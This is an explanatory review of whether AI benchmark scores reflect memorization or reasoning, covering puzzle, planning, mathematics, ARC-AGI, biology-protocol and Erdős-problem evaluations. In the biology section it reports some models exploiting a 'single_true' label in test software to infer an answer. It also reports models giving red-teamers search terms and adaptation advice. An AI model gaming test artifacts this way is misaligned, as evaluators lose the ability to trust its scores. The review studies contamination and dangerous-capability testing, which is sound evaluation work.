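Other critics argued that many of the failures had nothing to do with reasoning. Lawsen (2025) noted in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, that the river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The Apple team had tested such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also estimated that a Hanoi solution takes about 10 tokens per move. At that rate, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, within the 64,000 the researchers allowed, but thirteen need about 82,000.

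Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and all Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks from their revised paper. They kept their main conclusion because the models made errors long before they reached the token limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255. Lawsen answers that models often cut long solutions short on purpose, and the Alignment Forum reply found something similar. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then output a wrong list of moves without working through it.

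Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output limits explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and each new prompt started from the position the model had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which also used Hanoi, likewise concluded that token limits were not the main constraint. Output limits explain the failures on very tall stacks, but probably not those at eight disks.

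A better explanation for the failures at eight disks may be that small errors build up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied long repetitive tasks, a class in which they include Hanoi. They propose that slight inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens accumulate until they push it to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* is

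*a* = *γ*(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where *r* is a noise rate, *q* is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and *γ* and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. When *q* is 2, this simplifies to *a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

If *r* is 0.0001 and *c* is the number of Hanoi moves, accuracy is almost 100% for five disks, 46% for seven, 14% for eight and 1% for ten. These illustrative values show that accuracy can collapse even if the solver uses the same correct method throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most results well but failed completely on one task.

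If this account is right, checking each move should prevent the collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that prompts a model repeatedly for each Hanoi move and accepts an answer only when it leads every alternative by a set number of votes. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. This shows that very long solutions are possible when something corrects the errors, but not whether a model worked out the method or remembered it.

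Lawsen's main evidence that the models could reason has the same weakness. He asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with fifteen disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. The recursive Hanoi program is a common exercise in programming courses, and Shojaee and colleagues note that standard solutions to all their puzzles are probably in the training data. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, but it could easily have memorized it.

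Shojaee and colleagues also found that including the algorithm in the prompt did not improve the scores. The result was the same for a less familiar puzzle about swapping checkers, which weakens the Alignment Forum reply's interpretation that the models already knew the algorithm. If the difficulty lies in following a long procedure, supplying the algorithm won't help whether or not the model had memorized it.

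The river-crossing results changed a great deal once researchers left out the impossible cases. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat that holds three. The 100-pair version takes 197 crossings, but its solution is easy because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The number of pairs, like the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, is a poor measure of how much reasoning the puzzle requires.

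The contrast between Hanoi and the river crossing is weak evidence about recall. The puzzles differ in how familiar they are, how long their solutions are and whether they require a search, and nobody in the dispute separated these factors. The change of name in the three-pair puzzle is a cleaner comparison because it leaves the logic unchanged.

### Planning puzzles in disguise

Researchers in automated planning had already tried changing the names systematically. Their standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot picks up, puts down, stacks and unstacks blocks. The tester gives the model a formal description of the conditions each action requires and the changes it causes, and the model must write a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

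Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with different names for the actions and relations. *AlgoPilot* (2026) explains that the new names keep a model from recognizing the puzzle, so it has to infer what each action does from the conditions and effects. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists twenty renaming schemes, including real words with unhelpful meanings ("attack", "succumb", "overcome", "feast") and nonsense strings such as "tltezi". *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses labels like "act3" for stacking and "pred7" for one block being on another, and doesn't tell the model that the names are scrambled.

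A conventional planning program searches through the legal actions, so its results don't depend on what the actions are called, but a language model's do. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models on Blocksworld and seven other domains from a 2023 planning competition, then replaced every name with a random string. The number of tasks solved fell from 20 to none for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1, and from 205 to 152 for GPT-5.

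Some of GPT-5's 26% drop probably has nothing to do with memory, because a name like "stack" is a clue to what an action does, and random strings are harder to copy accurately and tell apart. Some recall may also survive the renaming, since a model could match the actions to those in Blocksworld by their effects and translate them back. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 had recalled a quarter of its plans. Still, GPT-5 solved 152 tasks without any familiar names, which is much better evidence of planning than its score on the original versions. This also makes GPT-4.1's complete failure look like a limitation of older models.

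### Completing half-finished mathematics problems

Many of the best-known mathematics problems also appear online with full solutions. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible sign of recall in models' results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 exams, which suggests that the 2025 exams were easier, but the models scored lower on them.

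*Reasoning or Memorization?* (AAAI 2026) tested for memorized problems more directly. The researchers gave each model only the beginning of a problem and counted how often it produced the rest word for word. They compared two Qwen2.5 models with Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of problems completed exactly.

| Test | Model | First 80% shown | First 60% shown | First 40% shown |
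|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In one example, the prompt asked how many integers *n* greater than 1 meet a condition, but cut off before stating the condition. Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama continued with a different question and got the original one wrong.

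Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw only the first 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench problems, it answered 2% correctly, about the same as Llama's 1%. The results with 80% of the text are less informative, because the end of a problem is often a stock phrase that a model can guess. Llama completed nearly 18% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw that much.

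These results leave little doubt that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized a large part of MATH-500, though it may also have been able to solve many of those problems. A problem's age doesn't reliably show whether a model has memorized it. When given the first 60% of the text of each problem in MinervaMath, a set from 2022, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of only 0.4% of them.

### Random rewards and newly generated arithmetic

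*Reasoning or Memorization?* investigates a strange finding about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama models barely improved or got worse. One explanation was that Qwen2.5 already had strong mathematical abilities that almost any training would bring out. Another was that the training helped it retrieve memorized answers.

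To choose between these explanations, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. The program generated the problems after Qwen2.5's release, so the model could not have memorized their answers. The model's accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, except for a peak at three steps under one prompt format.

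The answers are often long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers. If the model's answer is *x* and the correct one is *y*, the reward is

1 − 0.5 · min(|*x* − *y*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*x* − *y*|/(|*y*| + *ε*), 1),

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.2 instead of 100 earns about 0.90.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained with accurate rewards and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Performance collapsed when the researchers inverted the rewards so that better answers earned less.

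Even on MATH-500, much of the apparent gain from training was due to the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored poorly at the start because the researchers used a chat format that it had never been trained on. Training largely raised its score to what it could already achieve without that format.

The researchers also suggest how random rewards could strengthen memorized answers. The training algorithm stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, and because a probability can't exceed 1, the limit never blocks an increase. Random rewards then tend to make likely tokens even more likely. On MATH-500, the likely tokens often spell out an answer the model has memorized.

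This is strong evidence against random rewards improving mathematical reasoning in general, but weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways besides being new, and the two experiments used different reward rules. The proposed mechanism would also strengthen any answer the model was already confident about, including one it had worked out rather than memorized. New competition problems as hard as those in MATH-500 would have made a better comparison.

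### ARC-AGI and familiarity with a test's format

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to make memorized solutions useless. In the original version, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from task to task, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps some tasks unpublished.

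Models can still become familiar with the format. ARC Prize found a sign of this in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as digits with no mention of colors, but its chain of thought described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colors ARC uses for those digits. It must have learned this color code in training. This doesn't show that the model had seen the particular task, and it looks more like what Li and Flanigan call task contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, argues that leading models' reasoning still depends on how well their knowledge covers a subject, and that this leads to new forms of contamination. Four major developers published ARC-AGI scores in 2025, so they had a reason to train on similar puzzles.

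In its review of 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best verified commercial model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. A system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. Recall sometimes lowered scores on this version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models repeatedly treated unfamiliar games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Sokoban, and chose their actions accordingly.

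## Laboratory protocol tests and what a remembered protocol shows about danger

AI developers use laboratory protocols, many of them published, to test whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous work. The results affect decisions about which safeguards the model needs.

### How test writers make a troubleshooting question

Most of these tests ask a model to troubleshoot, which means explaining why an experiment failed and how to fix it. A test writer usually makes a question as follows:

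1. Choose a protocol that works.
2. Change or remove a step so that the experiment will fail.
3. Describe the failed result.
4. Ask how to correct the procedure.

ProtocolQA, from the research organization FutureHouse, applies this method to published protocols. The original questions are multiple choice, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require a short written answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the protocols as common and the inserted errors as egregious. Both features make it easier to answer from recall, because a common protocol probably appears many times in the training data and a glaring error is easy to spot compared with the remembered original.

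If the DNA question included the whole protocol, a model that remembered the original could find the water wash by comparing the two versions. It would give the same answer even if the test writer deleted the fact that the final tube was empty.

BioLP-bench makes this comparison less useful. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that a model must find the mistake that would make an experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes. The benchmark covers 11 techniques, including DNA sequencing and viral infection. In the DNA example, the test writer might replace the ethanol with water but also lengthen one centrifuge spin and specify a larger tube. A model that compares this version with the original finds three differences and must decide which one matters. If the protocol has 20 steps, the comparison still raises its chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 20 to 1 in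 3.

Meta tested four open-weight models on BioLP-bench, and they scored between 12.5% and 25.0%. None was among the strongest models of 2026, but their low scores show that training on public protocols does not guarantee success on questions made from them.

### Private protocols and blocked websites

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench in 2025 from protocols that were not available online. It was preparing to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and had asked outside experts to review how it tested them for dangerous capabilities. After the review, it added an uncontaminated protocol test, among other changes.

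Scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics wrote out protocols they had used in their own laboratories. Anyone who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to change at least several steps significantly. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the scientists submitted more than 100 protocols and that 52 remained after quality checks. Each protocol has three questions, and for each question the scientist introduced a realistic error and described the failed result. As a human baseline, 12 other PhD-level scientists answered one question per protocol. Their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, and OpenAI treats a model score above that as a warning sign.

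The altered steps make comparison with a published source misleading. Suppose a scientist's own DNA protocol uses a homemade salt solution, a longer wait before the last step, and two small portions of water at the end instead of one. A model that remembers the kit manual will find three differences that have nothing to do with the failure. But requiring several altered steps doesn't help if the inserted error is in a step the scientist left unchanged, such as the ethanol wash, because the model can still find the error by comparing that step with the manual.

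OpenAI's Labwork Bench measures whether a model can link changes in real laboratory protocols to experimental outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the test's data as "proprietary and thus uncontaminated". But proprietary data can still be contaminated, because a company's private protocol can share most of its steps with published ones. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which had additional training in the life sciences, scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. This 7-point gain could as easily reflect more biological knowledge as better reasoning.

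A model that can browse the web can look up a protocol during the test instead of remembering it. Wallace and colleagues blocked certain sites for ProtocolQA, including protocols.io, where scientists post their methods. OpenAI also used a classifier to flag browsing sessions that looked like cheating, and staff reviewed every flagged session. These measures limit what a model can look up, but it may still remember any protocols.io page that was in its training data.

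### Scores on public and private protocols

In August 2025, every model OpenAI reported on scored below the expert marks on both ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. The table adds the results OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and for GPT-6 Astra in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| | ProtocolQA, open-ended (published protocols) | TroubleshootingBench (private protocols) |
|---|---|---|
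| Experts, 80th percentile | 54% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 41.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct | 45.4% | 63.5% |

The last row is an upper bound, in which OpenAI counts as correct all the biology questions that Astra declined for safety reasons. Sources also describe the 54% figure differently. The 2025 model card calls it the "consensus" expert score and gives 42% as the median, while Wallace and colleagues and the later cards call 54% the 80th percentile.

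Recall of published protocols should produce higher scores on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, which uses private protocols. The experts fit that pattern, scoring about 18 points lower on TroubleshootingBench, but Astra scores 7 points higher on it. A model that depended on the published originals should have lost at least as much as the experts did, so Astra's result is evidence against the idea that recall accounts for most of what current models achieve on protocol tests.

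However, the evidence is not strong. The tests have 108 and 156 questions, so the 7-point gap has a standard error of at least 6 points from chance alone. The two expert marks come from different groups of people, and the 80th percentile of 12 scientists depends on the best two or three. OpenAI suspects that TroubleshootingBench is close to saturation, the point at which better models stop getting better scores. If it saturates near 50%, many of the remaining questions may have answers that nobody could work out from the text. ProtocolQA may have a similar ceiling, which would hide any benefit from recall.

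### Why a lower private score would not prove recall

Even if models had scored much lower on private protocols, recall would be only one possible explanation, because the private questions may also be harder. A model that scored 54% on ProtocolQA and 36% on TroubleshootingBench would match the experts on both, so difficulty alone could explain its 18-point drop. The comparison with experts is imperfect, though, because they know many common protocols by heart and may also benefit from recall.

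Question format also has a large effect. The four models that scored 12.5% to 25.0% on BioLP-bench, which requires written answers, scored 43.6% to 51.0% on a private multiple-choice protocol test that Meta developed with outside experts. Meta also has a private test of laboratory knowledge in two formats. The models scored 69.5% to 76.5% when each question had a single correct option, but 28.7% to 42.2% when several options could be correct. The two sets contained different questions, so format may not explain the whole gap. Still, because scores on two private sets differed by more than 30 points, one can conclude little from comparing a public test in one format with a private test in another.

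Private protocols may also depend on know-how that nobody has written down. TroubleshootingBench concentrates on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up at the bench, such as how thoroughly to grind up a tissue sample. A model can reason well and still miss the answer if neither the question nor anything it has read mentions the relevant fact. Such a question isn't knowledge-lean, so a low score may reflect missing experience instead of poor reasoning, even though the test no longer rewards memory of the literature.

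It is also hard to tell which knowledge is unwritten. OpenAI and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a private set of 60 multiple-choice questions, some with answers meant to be known only to people who had tried the protocol. Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% with refusals counted as correct. A model has never tried a protocol, so it must have inferred the answers, guessed some of them, or learned them from its training data, which could contain the answers even though the questions were private.

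### Tests that supply the published protocol

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, August 2026) gave each model the published protocol and internet access instead of blocking websites, then asked how to modify the protocol for a new experiment. A model that remembered the original had little advantage over one that didn't.

The researchers work at Benchling, which makes software that laboratories use to record experiments. They compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified for real work, and used the differences to write questions and scoring rubrics. The final set has 149 tasks from 96 published protocols, each reviewed by at least two scientists with PhDs. A good answer has to cover the consequences of a change as well as the change itself. In the DNA example, if a scientist wanted to process ten times as many cells, the model would have to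 consider whether the column could hold that much DNA and whether the volumes in later steps should change.

Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at tasks that depended on tacit knowledge or on an expert's sense of the best approach. Even when the researchers kept only the best of ten answers to each task, Claude Opus 5 missed about a quarter of the credit.

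These scores are better evidence of adaptation than a ProtocolQA score, but they don't rule out recall. Other scientists may have published the same modification, and a model could remember or look up their account. No human experts took the test, so nobody knows how 59.2% compares with an expert's score. The researchers also chose difficult tasks, so models may do better on everyday adjustments.

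### Published methods compared with an unpublished one

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison. It gave AI agents, which are models with software tools, three practical tasks in molecular biology. In the first, the agent designed DNA fragments that would join together by a standard technique, and in the second, it wrote a program for a laboratory robot to carry out that technique. Published sources describe both in detail. The third was a sequence-design problem that could have harmful uses and that, according to the researchers, had no published method.

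Several models refused the third task. The table shows the four that attempted all three without substantial refusals, together with the human experts. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| | Fragment design (published method) | Robot program (published method) | Sequence problem (no published method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
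| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Human experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

All four models did worse on the unpublished problem than on fragment design, and three also did worse on it than on the robot program. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain these results, because the experts found the unpublished problem about as hard as the robot program. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have a strong grasp of established methods but are weaker at conceptual leaps.

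The human scores are only a rough guide to difficulty, though. The experts had to write code, as the agents did, and some lost marks for programming errors. Biologists would normally do the design tasks with dedicated software or by hand. The comparison also rests on only three tasks, which differ in many ways besides whether anyone had published a method.

A problem with no published method may still have a known solution. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a GPT-5.6 model with fewer built-in restrictions set a new high score on a harder version of the sequence problem. The model reliably identified a method that was already known but inconvenient to use, so its score can't be treated as a measure of invention alone.

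### The case for counting recall as dangerous

There is a serious objection to removing recall from these tests. If the step that makes a procedure dangerous is in a published paper, a model that remembers the paper can pass the step on to someone who wants to cause harm, whether or not the model can reason. An evaluator who removed every question with a published source would give a low score to a model with an excellent memory and poor reasoning, and might then approve the model's release even though it could recite what a novice needed.

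OpenAI's risk categories support this objection. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it could, among other things, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Information about known threats is the kind a model might recall. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their study that many harmful capabilities come from "synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning".

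Published instructions can also be enough for a model to do real laboratory work without discovering a new method. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the manufacturer's instructions for a routine DNA assembly kit and asked it to program a robot. The model corrected its code when the robot's software reported errors, and the robot then assembled the DNA successfully in all three experiments.

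The objection shows that evaluators should measure recall, but a recall-inflated score on a harmless protocol test is a poor way to do it, because remembering one text doesn't imply remembering another. A model's training data may include hundreds of manuals with the DNA purification protocol but no copy of a rare hazardous procedure, especially since some developers filter out such material, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Remembering the purification protocol would raise the model's ProtocolQA score without making it more useful for the hazardous procedure. An ability to find faults by reasoning would be more likely to carry over. The same score can therefore imply quite different levels of danger, depending on whether it came from recall or reasoning.

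Filtering may be less effective than this reply assumes. OpenAI roughly halved several biological datasets used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. But these were two different models, and if a dataset contains a hundred copies of a protocol, halving it would still leave about fifty. Removing every copy of a rare document could have a much larger effect.

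Evaluators also have to consider what a person could find without the model, because the High level depends on counterfactual uplift, the help a novice gets beyond what was already available. In one test that Meta ran, each question depended on information from a particular scientific paper, and models scored much higher when given a search tool, which people can use too. A model that recalls a published method may still save a novice a lot of time by choosing among conflicting sources or explaining terms, but a test score does not measure the time saved.

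It is better to test knowledge and troubleshooting separately, since a model can do well on one and poorly on the other, and an average score would hide the difference. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests and to do as well as possible on biology. The model became very capable at answering written questions about biological threats, but it stayed below the expert baseline at finding errors in protocols, even though its extra training had included internet protocols with errors inserted for practice.

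### What each kind of score supports

A high score on ProtocolQA or BioLP-bench is evidence that a model gives its users access to known methods. Recall is a legitimate way to earn that score, as long as evaluators don't describe the result as reasoning. The evidence applies only to protocols about as common in the training data as the ones in the test.

To test adaptation, evaluators need tasks in which the model has to change a known method or find faults in a changed one. *BenchBench-Protocol* is the clearest example because every model receives the original. TroubleshootingBench also provides some evidence, although a wrong answer may only mean that the model lacked practical experience. Conversations with a model can reveal the same ability. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that developed ABC-Bench, had three experts question pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. The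 models avoided giving explicit protocols, but they suggested search terms for finding existing ones and explained how to adapt them to particular uses. SecureBio judged that the models' caution probably limited how much they could help novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from high-level direction.

Testing whether a model can solve unpublished problems requires answers it could not have read. OpenAI's four tests for the Critical level use experimental measurements, which in three of the tests come from unpublished sources. In one of the four, the model must predict how single changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. OpenAI gives the model measurements for about half of the 411 changes and asks it to predict the rest, which exclude the best-studied changes. Perfect predictions would score 1, and OpenAI provisionally treats 0.60 as the warning level.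 Astra scored 0.40 and also fell short of the warning level on the other three tests.

Using unpublished data doesn't rule out every shortcut. In an older OpenAI test, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some early versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because the test software contained the label "single_true". The label gave away part of the answer just as a remembered paper would, although it had nothing to do with training data.

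SecureBio's assessment includes a case that is hard to attribute to recall. Given a set of samples and a research aim, one version of GPT-5.5 proposed experiments that largely matched those in a later study, which was still unpublished. The model could not have read that study, but it may have read the earlier papers that made those experiments the natural next step, so the match is better evidence of competent planning than of originality.

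Recall usually raises a score, so a model that scores low on published protocols probably can't troubleshoot them by memory or by reasoning, as long as it was trying and the marking was fair. Contamination is therefore unlikely to have made OpenAI's 2025 models look safer than they were when they scored below the experts on ProtocolQA. A low score on private protocols is less reassuring, because a model that fails to find the fault in a laboratory's own procedure may still remember the published one in full.

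## Open research questions whose answers were already published

A model can't recall the answer to a question that nobody has answered, because training data can't contain a solution that doesn't exist. But nobody can read everything ever published to confirm that a question is unanswered. When a list marks a problem as open, it usually means that the people who compiled the list don't know of a solution, and a language model may have trained on a paper they missed.

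### What "open" meant on the Erdős list

Most of the evidence comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before he died in 1996. The English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom had trouble keeping track of which ones were solved. AI companies later realized his list could serve as a benchmark.

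In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't personally know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published work he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

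Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that the work began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about Erdős problem #339, which he thought looked too easy to still be open. ChatGPT gave him a reference. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Such solutions are easy to lose, because a minor Erdős problem is rarely worth a journal article and later papers rarely cite the answer.

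This was useful work, but it was a literature search. A search produces a reference, so anyone can open the paper and see who solved the problem. A model that learned the same solution during training may write out the argument without a reference, as if it were new. Neither result is evidence that the model can solve open problems, but the argument without a reference is much harder to recognize as existing work.

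A similar mistake occurred two months later with Problem #333. On Christmas morning, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto posted a proof that he and a friend, Liam Price, had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

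### The Gemini study of 700 problems

The user who corrected Barreto was on a team led by Google DeepMind that already knew about the 1977 paper because its AI system, Aletheia, had found it. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report running Aletheia, a mathematics research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. Aletheia checks its own solutions, and it rated 212 of them potentially correct.

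Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often one that made it trivial. The remaining 13 answered the intended question.

The hardest step was finding out whether those 13 answers were new. The team searched the literature, consulted outside experts and read Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had taken a solution from a source. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four because earlier work turned up, not because of mathematical errors. The team first posted its paper with a count of five new solutions and eight old ones, and later reduced the five to four.

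Two of the four remaining solutions answer a whole problem, and the other two each answer one part of a multi-part problem. In five of the other nine cases, Aletheia identified a published solution. In the last four, it wrote out a solution that people later found in earlier work.

Those four cases bear most directly on recall. A reasoning log can show that a model opened or mentioned a paper, but not what the model absorbed in training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training without crediting the source.

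They consider problem #1089 a very likely example. It asks how many points in a space of *d* dimensions are needed to guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. A 1981 paper answers the question in a remark, apparently written without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's log contains many mentions of the paper's 1983 sequel but no record of Aletheia opening the 1981 paper itself. But a remark in one obscure paper is hard to memorize, so Aletheia may have worked out the answer from the better-known theory in the sequel.

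Problem #397 is harder to judge. Write *C*(*m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways for one product of these numbers to equal another, with no number repeated. One solution is

*C*(3) · *C*(4) · *C*(50) = *C*(2) · *C*(6) · *C*(49).

Aletheia found a formula that gives a solution like this for every whole number *k* from 3 upward:

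*C*(*k*) · *C*(2*k* − 2) · *C*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 2) = *C*(*k* − 1) · *C*(2*k*) · *C*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 1).

There are therefore infinitely many. Essentially the same question had appeared in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so Aletheia may have remembered a posted solution. But a strong model could also have found the formula by experiment, and checking it takes a few lines of algebra.

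Problem #935 offers the best evidence against copying from a particular source. The powerful part of a number is what remains after removing every prime that divides it only once. Part of the problem asks whether the powerful part of *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) can exceed *n*² by an arbitrarily large factor. Aletheia used the equation *x*² − 8*y*² = 1, which has infinitely many whole-number solutions, and set *n* = 8*y*², so that *n* + 1 = *x*². Both *n* and *n* + 1 then equal their own powerful parts. The smallest example is 8 and 9, or 2³ and 3². Aletheia then showed that *n* + 2 can be a multiple of the square of an arbitrarily large prime, so the factor can be arbitrarily large too.

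Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, had posted the same construction in a comment under another problem less than two weeks before Aletheia's run. Aletheia didn't copy it, since the comment came after the model's training cutoff and, according to the logs, Aletheia had not visited the page. But Feng and colleagues say that the argument is well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise, so the model had probably seen its main ingredients.

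They call their count of new solutions an upper bound, since someone may still find earlier ones. They also think it plausible that mathematicians noticed some of the remaining results years ago and didn't bother to publish them. If so, the model could not have read those solutions, and its work would be independent even though it wasn't first. A search for earlier publications therefore mainly helps establish whether a solution is new, rather than whether the model recalled it.

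### Tao's spectrum of contamination

The mathematician Terence Tao treats contamination by earlier literature as a matter of degree, according to a summary of his 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians lecture in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). At one end, the solution is already in the literature, and so in the training data, and the model reproduces it. Toward the other end, the model applies or recombines known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research.

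The problems in the table run roughly from the first end to the second.

| Problem | What already existed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| #333 | A 1977 theorem that settles it | Repeated the argument and cited the paper in its last line |
| #1089 | A published remark that answers it | Wrote a solution that didn't mention the remark |
| #652 | A theorem that gives the answer almost at once | Applied the theorem |
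| #728 | Related work by the mathematician Pomerance | Gave a new solution that seems to follow his approach |
| #1051 | Partial results and a classical method | Gave the first full solution |
| Unit distance | Tools from a distant branch of mathematics | Used them to disprove the conjecture |

Aletheia's solution to #652 shows a small sign of recall. It cited a theorem that the team could not find, and the closest real theorem has different exponents. A model that had looked up the theorem would probably have copied the exponents correctly, so Aletheia seems to have recalled it imperfectly. The solution still worked after the team corrected the exponents. Recall supplied the main tool, and the reasoning consisted of recognizing that the theorem applied.

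Human mathematicians also work by recombining what they know, so a solution that recombines known results is a real achievement, though it is weaker evidence that the model reasons well without relying on stored knowledge. Because research problems of this kind draw heavily on prior knowledge, even a wholly original solution is little evidence of how a model would do on tasks that need almost none.

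It can also be difficult to judge how original a solution is. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously hard problem may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from repackaged work.

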